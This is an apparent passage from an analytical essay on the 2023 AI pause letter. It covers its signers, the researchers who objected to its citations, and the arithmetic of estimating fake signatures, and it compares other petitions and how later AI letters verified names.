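Press coverage in the first week tended to mix these objections up with other problems. Vice reported in one sentence that signatories had "walked back their positions", that some names were fake, and that many experts opposed the letter. A Guardian story did much the same, and added that researchers cited in the letter had condemned the use of their work. All of this embarrassed the Institute, but the people involved had different connections to the list. Yann LeCun never signed. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI signed but had doubts about the main demand. Ken Holstein signed and then asked the Institute to remove his name. Timnit Gebru, a computer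 scientist, did not sign, but the Institute had cited a paper she co-wrote.

The researchers cited in the letter had not supported it, but Reuters wrote in the headline of its story about them that AI experts "disown" the campaign. Anyone who read only the headline might think these experts had once supported the letter.

Some people who did not sign the letter also worried about AI. Mollman counted Geoffrey Hinton among the critics of the pause, although Hinton left Google that year to warn people about the technology. He objected that if American labs stopped, the research would happen in China. Vice quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calling the letter's questions about machines replacing humanity "nonsense". But Narayanan also wrote that the long-term concerns were valid, and complained that people kept using them to divert attention from present harms.

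### Signers who qualified their support

Mostaque's first statement backed the pause without reservation. He had probably prepared it in advance, since Bloomberg and *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* both quoted it in the same words. Within hours he qualified his support, writing on Twitter on 29 March that he did not think "a six month pause is the best idea". In another post that day, reproduced in ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research*, he doubted that a pause would "do much" but said he had "signed in the spirit of the letter", which he took to be transparency, coordination and better governance.

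These posts are hard to reconcile with his first statement. Either he changed his mind overnight, or the prepared statement was stronger than his actual view. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that he had renounced one of the letter's demands, which is fair, and that demand was the central one.

Gary Marcus is a different case because he had reservations about the letter but did not retract anything. Vice nevertheless linked him with Mostaque, introducing Mostaque's doubts with the word "similarly" straight after quoting Marcus. Marcus had told Reuters that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right", and he then spent much of 29 March defending it on Twitter. When a critic suggested that the signers did not care about algorithmic bias, Marcus replied that he had repeatedly raised concerns about how existing systems perpetuate past bias. He also wanted people to "stop dichotomizing",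 presumably between present and future risks.

Peter Stone, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who chaired a long-running study of AI's implications, told Wired that he did not agree with everything in the letter. He was not personally worried about existential dangers, one of the letter's main reasons for a pause. But he thought people had barely had time to explore ChatGPT's benefits and possible misuses before OpenAI upgraded it with GPT-4, and he wanted more experience before anyone raced to build the next model.

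Other signers backed the letter with few or no reservations. Marc Rotenberg, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, called it "timely and important", and his organisation was about to ask the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. An engineer at a large technology company, speaking anonymously to Wired, worried that a six-month pause might be too short. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote in the *FLI open letter* thread on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had signed the letter and strongly supported it.

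Two computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, also stood by their signatures when Shani Murray interviewed them for a university article. Pierre Baldi said that unforeseen dangers were the main reason for seeking a moratorium. Padhraic Smyth agreed, and said researchers were far from fully understanding the limitations and dangers of these models.

### Whether signers backed out

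The Guardian reported that some signers had "backed out" but did not name any. Holstein, an assistant professor of human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon, is the only named signer known to have withdrawn.

Holstein did so a day after signing, as scientists began to argue about what to demand. Wired added this to its story late on 29 March. Although he seems to have changed his mind about the letter, he still worried about the speed of AI development. He told Wired that the field was "very much in a 'move fast and break things' phase" and that regulators might be unable to keep up.

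There may have been others. When the Institute removes a name at the signer's request, the public list just gets shorter, and people who regret signing have little reason to tell a reporter. The Guardian may also have known of cases it did not describe. Still, a claim about several people needs more than one example. If the story's count included Mostaque, its wording was wrong. Vice's phrase "walked back" suits him better, because he criticised the pause but is not reported to have asked to leave the list.

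### What 37 early signers told two students

The best evidence about less famous signers comes from Struckman and Kupiec, the two MIT students who asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, reasoning that an email from an MIT address would at least reach the MIT inboxes. They asked for a half-hour conversation and offered two questionnaires to people who had no time to talk.

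They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 percent. Twenty-one of the contributions were interviews. The group came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several doubted that a pause was realistic or even the right step, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed expected a pause.

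Some signers disagreed with much more of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer "didn't read it all" and did not accept all of it. Perilli said he did not want OpenAI, or any other company, "to stop doing what it's doing", which is hard to reconcile with signing a demand that OpenAI stop training more powerful models for half a year.

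Others did want a pause. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back and let everybody breathe. Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, wanted humanity to have more time to prepare. James Koppel, a software researcher, presumably thought six months was far too short, since he did not think anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humankind was too much.

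People with nearly opposite views signed the letter. Many of them seem to have decided the way Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, did. "You weigh it up," he said, adding that on average the letter's sentiment matched what he believed.

The study shows that such signers existed, but not how common they were. Of the 143 people contacted, 106 contributed nothing. The doubters could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter of the 143, if all 106 had hoped for a pause, to nearly all of them, if none had. The students describe their sample as exceptionally small and biased, and they wrote the paper for a course, without peer review.

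The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Signers with complicated feelings about the letter may have been more eager to explain them than those who simply agreed, but signers who regretted signing may have preferred to ignore the email. The sample also leans towards MIT and the earliest signers, many of whom the Institute had invited personally. Those people may not resemble the tens of thousands who later found the form by themselves.

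The timing of the interviews is another problem. Most took place in late April and early May, when no pause was in sight and critics had spent a month attacking the letter, so signers might well have remembered being more sceptical than they had been when they signed. This matters less for Vardi and Baeza-Yates, who objected to the letter's contents and didn't just doubt that it would bring about a pause.

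Unlike many people quoted in the press, all the study's interviewees read and approved the way the students had presented them, so Vardi's remark is unlikely to be a misquotation or a joke taken too seriously.

### Why they signed anyway

The contributors all thought that AI companies were moving too fast. They differed over whom they wanted to reach by saying so.

Some wanted to help the companies. Reiner thought the letter gave them "some cover" for being cautious. A company that slows down alone may lose its market to a rival, even if its staff would prefer to slow down, so a public demand that everyone stop could give it an excuse to do so. Perilli was much less hopeful, and asked whether people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

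Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro University in Sweden, signed hoping to make politicians and the public aware of the dangers of uncontrolled development. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with the attention and the proposed regulations even if the moratorium failed.

Vardi signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including people from industry, called AI too important to leave to the free market. He wanted people to deal with the dangers already present, and said that "doomsday is not upon us". Baeza-Yates signed because he thought the letter could have a public impact "given the main signatories".

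This is a sensible way to run a campaign, because no short text could match the views of a thousand specialists, and someone who waits for a perfect letter will never sign one. But the letter would impress regulators and newspapers only if they believed the signers meant it, and some signers were counting on that effect while privately rejecting the request. Rosman, who agreed with the letter on balance, did nothing wrong by signing, but signing is harder to defend for someone who thought the central demand was a mistake.

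Doubting that a pause would happen is a much smaller disagreement with the letter than not wanting one. Musk said in June that he had wanted to state "for the record" that he thought labs should pause, whether or not anyone agreed. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. Both men could sincerely ask for a pause they did not expect, as petition signers often do.

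### The cited researchers

Unlike the signers, the researchers who objected to the Institute's citations had not chosen to support the letter. They thought the Institute was using their work to back a claim they rejected.

Reuters reported objections from four of the researchers cited in the letter. Three had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper that criticised the environmental impact and built-in biases of large language models. A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a program that strings words together by probability, without understanding what they mean. The three were Timnit Gebru, who had worked at Google and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; and Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google and had become chief ethical scientist at the AI company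 Hugging Face.

Gebru made the most direct charge of misuse. The letter's first sentence is about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", but Gebru wrote on Twitter that, according to the paper, one of the biggest harms of large language models comes from claiming they have such intelligence. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" she asked. She also found it ironic that the Institute wanted to stop models more powerful than GPT-4 while doing little about GPT-4, and she mentioned data theft and badly paid African workers.

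Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". She said the paper had warned against a headlong rush to ever larger language models, but that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". The risks she listed were the concentration of power in the hands of people, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems.

Mitchell talked to Reuters more about the letter's priorities than about the paper. She said the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and framed AI in a way that benefited the Institute's supporters. She called ignoring the harms already happening "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

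On 31 March the three and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In its summary, they blame the harms on the people and corporations that deploy AI, and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They were also dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed the letter. Their dismay is understandable, but some of those professionals, including Vardi, were more worried about present harms than about doomsday.

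Despite the tone of the argument, the two sides agreed on several points. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four authors supported several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic media, and had proposed some of them in their own paper. They felt that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations. Like the Institute, they also opposed the race to build ever larger systems. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, they called the race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" rather than a fixed path on which people could choose only the speed.

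Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut, was the fourth objector. She had co-written a 2022 paper arguing that AI already posed serious risks because existing systems could influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She also thought it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter warning of propaganda and untruth, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. She added that Twitter's plan to charge for research data had directly affected her lab's work.

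The Institute also cited work by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety in California, but he stood by the letter. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating.

Reuters counted 12 pieces of research cited in the letter. The four objectors, or five with McMillan-Major, wrote two of them. Their objections raise a serious question about those two citations, but they don't show that the cited researchers as a group rejected the letter. The silence of most of the others isn't evidence of support either, since reporters may never have asked them.

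### Tegmark's reply about citations

Responding to the objectors, Tegmark told Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He said a citation did not mean that the researchers endorsed the letter, or that the Institute endorsed everything they thought.

Tegmark is right about citations in general. Scholars often cite people they disagree with, and readers don't assume that a cited author endorses the text. His reply would have been enough if Gebru had objected only to the Institute citing her in a letter she disliked.

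But her complaint was about the very sentence that carried the footnote. The Future of Life Institute had written there that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It added that extensive research had shown this, and put the footnote after the word "research". Gebru and Bender did not endorse that sentence, so the citation fails Tegmark's own test. (The test is also stricter than it needed to be. Normally a writer who cites a paper claims only that its findings support the point, whatever its authors may think.)

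A better defence of the footnote relies only on the cited findings. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute described current systems as already "human-competitive at a very wide range of tasks". If that is true of models like GPT-4, then research on the harms of large language models is research on the harms of human-competitive AI, and "Stochastic Parrots" belongs in the footnote. But this defence assumes the description that Gebru said her paper warned against, so readers who share her view will still find the citation backwards.

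Dori-Hacohen's paper fits the letter's sentence better. If weaker systems can already make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous, stronger ones presumably can too, so her findings give the sentence some support. But they don't support its suggestion that the danger depends on AI becoming as intelligent as people. The Institute could have avoided much of the dispute by writing that AI systems can pose profound risks, without mentioning intelligence.

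Tegmark also said that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The Institute's FAQ made the same point, listing discrimination, misinformation, labour effects and environmental damage among the harms that deserved work, and naming regulations the Institute had supported to deal with them. This reasonably answers the accusation that the Institute did not care about present harms, but it does not fix the problem with the footnote.

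### How much agreement a signature implied

The Institute responded to doubts about its signers in the same FAQ. One question was about signatories who had "hedged their responses" and others who "claim they never signed", so the Institute was dealing with reluctant signers and fake ones together. "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK," it answered, adding that full consensus on such difficult issues was impossible. "Claim" was an odd word to use about people whose denials the Institute had accepted.

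The reply is entirely adequate for Marcus and Stone. Marcus thought the letter was imperfect and Stone did not share its existential fears, but both wanted developers to slow down, so readers who saw their names on the list would not have been seriously misled.

It is less convincing for the signers who rejected the request itself. The letter's main sentence begins "we call on all AI labs", and "we" includes the signers, so a reader could infer at the very least that each of them wanted a pause of six months or more. Baeza-Yates thought that was the wrong request, and Mostaque said it was not the best idea. Saying that they did not agree "a hundred percent" greatly understates their disagreement.

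Their signatures were still genuine. They had signed knowingly, and the Institute would have found nothing wrong if it had checked with them by email or phone. But the public list gave people's names and positions without their reservations, so readers couldn't tell from it that Koppel thought the next generation of models too dangerous to build, while Vardi disagreed with almost every line of the letter.

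## What critics concluded about signature counts, and whether it follows

Critics differed widely in what they concluded from the pause letter's false names. Some thought the Institute had handled its list carelessly in the first days, which is hard to dispute. Others refused to believe any of the signatures. A more moderate view is that readers could learn little from the total about how many people had really signed. This view is the most interesting because simple arithmetic can test it.

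### Who drew which conclusion

The most sweeping verdict came from people working in AI who told Gorrell they "didn't trust any of it". Gorrell did not name them and said only that there were "several". They thought nobody could vet the list, but that is no reason to doubt the signatures that reporters had confirmed.

It also doesn't follow that many of the entries are fake just because the form accepted anything, including fakes. Most people who fill in a form to support a letter do so because they support it, and people have little reason to impersonate an obscure software engineer.

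Forum users worried more about the letter's reputation than about the count. One LessWrong commenter thought most of the damage was done once LeCun had heard about his entry, regardless of what the Institute deleted later. Another called the exercise rather self-defeating. Neither said in those comments whether they wanted a pause. But in the Effective Altruism Forum's *FLI open letter* thread, a user called JWS, who supported the letter on balance, singled out the unverified signatures as a concern. Someone can share that concern and still think nearly every name was real.

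Vice mentioned the false names near the top of an article whose headline called the letter "a Huge Mess", but spent only a couple of sentences on them. Most of the article is about hype. For example, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, called the letter "essentially misdirection" because it drew attention to the hypothetical powers of language models and away from the harms they were already causing. Her objection doesn't depend on whether the signatures were genuine. PC Gamer mentioned the fake LeCun and Xi signatures in a story about researchers cited in the letter, but it credited Vice for the information, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

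The known examples of critics using the episode to argue against signature counts in general are a few quotations, forum comments and passing remarks from the letter's first days. Later writers may well have made the same argument.

Some later coverage, by contrast, repeated an early count without any caveat. In July, four months after the letter came out, Fortune (2023) wrote that "1,100 prominent technologists and A.I. researchers" had signed. That was roughly the number of names on the list on the first morning, when anyone could add a name and someone had added John Wick's. It was probably the least checked total in the letter's history, yet Fortune described everyone counted in it as prominent.

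### Whether the leading names were enough

The best reply to the critics is that the total number of signatures never mattered much. One defender of the letter on LessWrong conceded that the Institute had made mistakes with the signatures, but thought the harm would be fairly limited as long as the top 40 names were valid. This fits how most people used the list, since few can have read the thousand names below the famous ones.

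Another commenter objected that the Institute had definitely not validated the top 40 when the list went up, and doubted that it had done so since. The objection was clearly right about Tuesday night, when the Institute had not yet verified the names near the top. The defence was therefore false at first and mostly true about a day later. The delay matters because most people heard about the letter during that day.

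If the letter's weight comes from about 40 famous signatories, as this defence holds, then the other 30,000 add little, and the Future of Life Institute should not present them as evidence. But the Institute displays the total, 31,810, just below the letter's title, so it can't consistently answer doubts about the count by pointing to the famous names.

Supporters disagreed about whether the number of signatures mattered. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, Tristan Williams asked what a signature from someone without much professional standing would add, and whether a reader who came across "Tristan Williams, Tea Brewer" would wonder what he was doing there. Greg Colbourn replied that more signatures were better, because a global moratorium would need most of the world behind it. A few hundred fakes far down the list would hardly affect an appeal by experts, but they would matter more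 if the letter was a measure of public support, as Colbourn hoped.

### Five names out of 1,100

The five false names on record from the first days make up about 0.45 percent of the 1,100 or so names on display. Adding John Wick, an invented name rather than a stolen one, would raise the share to 0.55 percent. Leaving Ja Rule, whose entry rests on one hedged report, out of the original five would lower it to 0.36 percent. These figures count only the false names on record, so they don't establish that more than 99 percent of the list was genuine, as a defender of the letter might conclude.

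The 0.45 percent figure is a minimum for the share of fake signatures, not an estimate, because it counts only the fakes that somebody noticed. Suppose 55 of the 1,100 entries were fake, five in the names of famous people and 50 in the names of unknown people. If readers spotted all the famous fakes and none of the others, they would find five and calculate 0.45 percent, when the real share was 5 percent.

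The number of fakes caught is a minimum. Estimating the total requires knowing what proportion people caught, which nobody knows for the pause letter. Five caught fakes would mean ten in total if people caught half of them, or a hundred if they caught one in twenty.

There is some reason to think that few fake signatures went undetected. People who sign as a joke want to be noticed, so they are more likely to use a famous name such as Xi Jinping than to invent a lecturer in Ohio. But someone who wanted to inflate the total would choose names that nobody would question. Reading through the list for odd entries doesn't settle the matter, since it would miss these plausible fakes and might flag a real person with an unusual job, such as a tea brewer.

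The 0.45 percent figure also can't be applied to the later list of 31,810 signatures, where it would give about 145 false ones. The Institute had already deleted the known fakes and added an email check and a human review, which should have lowered the share of false signatures. But the share could also have risen, because the early list included hundreds of people whom the Institute had approached personally, while most later signers came through the open form.

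### What checking 300 names would show

A random sample avoids the problem of famous names because an obscure entry is as likely to be checked as Altman's. Somebody would draw 300 names at random from the full list, find each person's contact details independently, and ask whether they had signed.

If all 300 say yes, the list could still contain fakes that the sample missed by chance, but the result limits how many there can plausibly be. If a share *p* of the list is false, each draw has a 1 − *p* chance of picking a genuine name, and the chance of picking 300 in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, or about 4.9 percent when *p* is 1 percent. So if at least 1 percent of the list were false, a sample with no fakes would turn up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians would put the false share below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

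If a random sample of *n* names contains no fakes, the upper limit on the false share is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. For a sample of 300, that limit would be 1 percent, or about 318 false names on a list of 31,810.

The size of the list hardly affects this calculation, so a sample of 300 names would work nearly as well for a list of a million. A stricter limit needs a bigger sample, and a limit of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 answers with no fakes among them.

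If each name took ten minutes, checking 300 would take 50 hours, just over a working week for one person. Checking all 31,810 would take more than 5,000 hours. The people who told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" were right if they meant every name. But a small team could have worked out in a few days whether the list as a whole was roughly sound by checking 300 names. Nobody seems to have published such a check of the pause letter.

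A clean sample would largely settle the argument about the total, because even with 318 fakes, more than 31,000 people would really have signed. It would not comfort a professor whose name a prankster had used, and it would not reveal which names were false, so readers still couldn't be sure about any signature they had not checked.

We can't reliably estimate the share of false signatures from the Institute's checks on its most prominent signers, because it did not choose those people at random. Even if the top 40 had been a random sample and the Institute had confirmed them all, the false share could still have been as high as about 7 percent. The Institute also took the most care over these 40 names, so they are a poor guide to the remaining 31,770.

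### People who do not answer

The calculation assumes that all 300 people reply, which they won't. Struckman and Kupiec, the MIT students who wrote to early signers, heard back from 26 percent of them. At that rate, 300 emails would get 78 replies. A checker should do better, because the students were asking for a half-hour conversation and "Did you sign this letter?" takes a few seconds to answer. Even a very good response rate, though, would leave a serious problem.

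If 240 people in a sample of 300 confirm their signatures and 60 never reply, the false share of the sample could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent, since all 60 could be fake. Invented people don't answer email, so fakes would be concentrated in the group that didn't reply. Dropping those 60 and applying the rule of three to the other 240 gives an upper limit of 1.25 percent, but that limit covers only the kind of signer who replies.

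Following up with people who don't reply helps a lot. A checker could telephone them, write to a second address, or look for a public post in which they mention signing. Finding someone on a university website helps less, because it shows that the person exists, not that they signed. The follow-up has to be thorough, because three people who never answer add a percentage point to the worst case, as much as the margin of error in a sample where everyone replied.

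### The Oregon Petition

Joke names had embarrassed the organisers of other petitions long before 2023, and in one case a magazine drew a random sample of the signatures. That petition, the Oregon Petition of 1998, urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Arthur Robinson, a chemist in Cave Junction, Oregon, sent it to scientists by post. In Congress, opponents of the treaty cited its 15,000 signatures as evidence that many scientists rejected the usual view of global warming.

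According to The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998), environmental groups then found surprising names on the petition, including Perry S. Mason, John C. Grisham and Dr. Geri Halliwell, the name of one of the Spice Girls. Robinson admitted that the Halliwell entry was fake. He also acknowledged that he had made little attempt to verify signers' credentials, and said that with thousands of signatures "there's no way of filtering out a fake".

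The other names are less certain. A real chemist could have the same name as the television lawyer Perry Mason, and the newspaper put question marks after several of its suggested identifications.

The Halliwell form described the signer as a microbiologist in Boston. With a less famous name, probably nobody would have questioned it. A decade later, Robinson said that a 15-year-old girl had admitted to using the singer's name instead of her own, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spicing up the global warming debate again* (2008).

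By then the petition had about 32,000 signatures, almost as many as the pause letter has now, and Robinson conceded that 1,000 of them were under inquiry. That is about 3 percent, but it isn't an estimate of the share that were fake, because the 1,000 included real people counted twice and dead scientists who may well have signed while alive.

The sample appeared in *Climate of Uncertainty*, a short article by George Musser in the October 2001 Scientific American. The petition then had 17,100 signatures, and about 1,400 of the signers claimed to have a PhD in a climate-related science. The magazine picked 30 of these 1,400 at random and identified 26 of them in databases. Eleven still supported the petition, six would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, one had died, and five did not reply to repeated inquiries.

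The magazine's sample of 30 was inconclusive as a test of whether the signatures were genuine. The 11 people who still agreed and the six who had changed their minds evidently did sign, which accounts for 17 of the 30. The other 13 were four people the magazine could not identify, three who did not remember the petition, one who had died and five who never replied. Anywhere from none to all of those 13 may have signed, so the false share of the sample could be anything from zero to 43 percent.

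The sample was a better test of whether signers still agreed with the letter. Of the 17 who evidently signed, about a third would no longer sign. A perfect identity check would not have revealed this, because their signatures were genuine.

Scientific American also estimated, in what it called a crude extrapolation, that the petition's supporters included a core of about 200 climate researchers. It did not show its working, but of the 20 people who gave an answer, 11 still agreed with the petition, and three of those had relevant expertise. Three out of 20 would make 210 out of 1,400, while counting all 30 people in the sample would make only 140. The higher figure seems to assume that the people who could not be reached were like the ones who could, which is the same mistake as dropping the silent 60. Even if that assumption is right, the sample is so small that the result is compatible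 with anything from about 45 researchers to about 530.

The magazine sampled only people who claimed a PhD in a climate-related field, so its results are weak evidence about the remaining 15,700 signatures. Grist, an environmental news site, published a rougher check based on a web search for 100 names from the petition. About 2 percent were scientists with relevant training, 15 percent were other scientists or physicians, and 40 percent had no scientific credentials. The other 43 percent or so did not come up at all. The writer thought this highly improbable if those people existed, but many retired engineers have never appeared on a website. The search raises a fair doubt about how many of the signers were scientists, but it is very weak evidence that signers were invented.

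### The Great Barrington Declaration

The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 is more like the pause letter, because people signed it on a website and joke signatures appeared within days. Three professors, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, wrote it to argue against coronavirus lockdowns. They wanted governments to protect vulnerable people while everyone else resumed normal life and built up immunity.

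Ng's *Coronavirus*, in The Independent, reported that the organisers of the Great Barrington Declaration claimed on its website to have signatures from over 16,000 scientists and medical practitioners and more than 159,000 members of the public. The public list had dozens of fake names, including Dr Person Fakename, Dr Johnny Fartpants and at least seven entries for Dr Harold Shipman, the name of an English doctor who murdered his patients. Bhattacharya said the organisers did not have the resources to audit each signature.

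Jeffrey Tucker told Washington Examiner (2020) that there had been perhaps 250 fraudulent signatures in all, and estimated the share at 0.1 percent. Tucker was the editorial director of the American Institute for Economic Research, a think tank whose staff defended the declaration. His estimate is roughly consistent with the totals that Ng reported, which would put 250 fakes at 0.14 percent.

But the percentage depends heavily on which total is used. Many of the jokers called themselves doctors or professors, and it was the list of scientists and practitioners that gave the declaration its authority. If all 250 were on that list, they made up about 1.6 percent of it, more than ten times their share of the larger total. Tucker did not explain how he arrived at 250. If the organisers counted only the fakes they had found, 250 is also a minimum, because they would have caught an obvious fake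 like Dr Fartpants but missed a plausible one like Dr Susan Miller.

The journalist Nafeez Ahmed tested the signing process by filling in the form as a professor named "Mad Scientist", with an invented Harvard PhD. He reported that a simple email verification was enough to confirm his status as a scientist signatory, which shows a real weakness in email confirmation. Ahmed accepted that the declaration reflected the opinion of the 38 distinguished scientists who had signed it, but he objected to the claim that thousands of others supported it, because nobody could know whether they were scientists.

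His test shows that a fake could get through, but not how many did. A larger test could help estimate the number. If an organiser submitted 50 plausible fake entries through its own form and its reviewers stopped 40, it would know that about a fifth of such fakes get past them. It could then roughly estimate how many other fakes it had missed, and delete the test entries before publishing the list.

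Bhattacharya instead replied that the amount of correspondence he had received from health professionals and scientists made it clear that a very large number of experts agreed. This may have been true, but nobody else could check his inbox, which makes it a strange defence of a list whose advantage is that the public can read it.

The declaration's supporters blamed their opponents for the fakes. Phil Magness, a colleague of Tucker's, said that people who favoured lockdowns were submitting names such as Mickey Mouse to discredit the declaration, and that the organisers were deleting them. He had a motive to say this, and some of the people submitting joke names may just have been bored. But if readers treat every joke name as evidence that a letter lacks real support, anyone who dislikes a letter can quickly damage it by adding one. Mickey Mouse's signature is good evidence that the organisers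 did not check their list before publishing it, but very poor evidence that the other signatures are fake.

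## How later AI letters checked their signatures, 2023 to 2026

Two months after the pause letter, the organisers of another AI letter checked names before displaying them. A supporter complained that real signers were waiting too long for their names to appear.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signers say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

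Altman did sign this letter, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* on the day it came out. He does not seem to have denied it, and his name was still on the list in 2024. That list also included Bill Gates, the other man whose fake signature had topped the pause letter, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected when the Institute cited her work.

Someone who was helping the organisers gave the fullest description of the Center's checks in a forum comment. Before the launch, the Center had built a system that emailed signers at their work addresses, and a signature was valid only once the signer had confirmed it. The Center probably confirmed some people in another way, since the musician Grimes is on the list and presumably has no work address.

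The email check also held up some genuine signers because they didn't confirm their addresses. The Center made the confirmation emails more eye-catching and added a note to the form telling people to expect one.

After the email check, staff had to look into some entries by hand because the Center still wasn't sure that the address belonged to the person named. They also had to decide whether each signer met a standard for publication, because the organisers thought the statement would have more authority if everyone on the list had some standing. The helper did not say what the standard was, but the list's two categories, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", give some idea. Because of this standard, the length of the list doesn't show how many people tried to sign.

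All this took time, which frustrated the supporter. As far as he could tell, the Center had published no new names since at least a day before the announcement. If he persuaded somebody well known in their field to sign, that person would look for their own name and not find it. One person had already told him that the signatories were impressive but the organisation seemed untrustworthy. He also thought the list could help academics find out who else at their university was worried about AI, but only once the names were published.

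The supporter was partly wrong, since the Center had added some names after the launch, and he admitted that he had only been looking at the bottom of the list. The helper expected the rest to appear within days and conceded that the Center perhaps should have hired more people. The supporter's best point was that public attention would fade quickly. Fewer people will see a genuine name if it appears a week late. More staff would have shortened the wait without weakening the checks, and he offered to find volunteers.

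It is unclear whether the pause letter's fake signatures prompted the Center's caution. The Center surely knew about the earlier letter, since its director, Dan Hendrycks, had defended it to Reuters. But the helper did not mention the false names as a reason for the checks, and an organisation might well build an email check anyway. The supporter complained that this was the second such effort to lack basic competence at handling signatures, presumably with the pause letter in mind, but he was not an organiser and was asking for faster publication.

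There seems to be no record of a false or withdrawn signature on the extinction statement. The helper did not mention an anonymous option, and the displayed entries include names.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute again used an open form for its next big AI letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, which it dates to September 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until certain conditions were met. It had over 50,000 signatories according to an early newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, and 134,015 according to a copy of the Institute's website saved in June 2026.

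One person would need more than 370 hours to read that many entries at ten seconds each. The statement's website uses a platform called OpenLetter, where signers do much of this work. They look at one another's entries, including any linked social media accounts, and judge whether each entry seems real. Automated filters also remove fake and inappropriate entries. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Institute, funds the platform.

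Some raters may be trolls, so OpenLetter bases its authenticity filter on a method that Srijan Kumar and colleagues published in 2016. The method gives every rater a fairness score and every rated person a goodness score. A person's goodness is the average of the ratings they received, each multiplied by the rater's fairness. A rater's fairness falls when their ratings are far from the goodness scores of the people they rated. Each score depends on the other, so a computer recalculates both until they settle.

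Suppose a rating of +1 means "real" and −1 means "fake", and a professor gets two ratings of +1 and one of −1. If all three raters count equally, the professor's score is 0.33. But if the first two raters each have a fairness of 0.9, and the third has a fairness of only 0.2 because he habitually rates real people as fake, the score is (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2)/3, or 0.53. The third rating still lowers the score, but by much less. OpenLetter has not said what score an entry needs to stay on the list.

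The method needs many ratings to work. If one signer in ten rated ten others, each entry would get one rating on average, and nobody could tell careless raters from careful ones by comparing their answers. The number of signers who rate others is not public.

More ratings would not necessarily catch a prankster who gave a professor's real job title. Most raters know only what the entry shows, so a thousand strangers could agree that it looks genuine. A colleague who knew that the professor opposed the statement might spot the fake, if the platform showed them the entry. Linked accounts are better evidence because the prankster would have to control or imitate one.

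Signers also influence the order of the list by judging which of two other signers is more notable. A method from 2013 work by Chen and colleagues combines these judgments, allowing for unreliable judges, and signers who usually win their comparisons move up. This at least makes it clear how names reach the top. The Institute never explained that for the pause letter. But a fake Sam Altman signature would win nearly every comparison, so the authenticity filter has to remove it before the names are ranked.

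OpenLetter says it built crowd verification because longer lists give bad actors more chances to create fake accounts and undermine a letter. That describes what happened in March 2023 quite well, and Tallinn almost certainly knew about it, but OpenLetter explains its reason in general terms and does not mention the pause letter.

The Institute's two-level scheme, with its "verified" labels, is supposed to cover "all published signatures", so it may also apply to the statement, but the statement has a separate website with a different explanation. OpenLetter does not describe an anonymous option. Signers can ask it to delete their signatures, but no named withdrawal or false signature seems to be on record. With 134,015 entries, there has probably been at least one fake.

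### Pacing the Frontier

Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which came out on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

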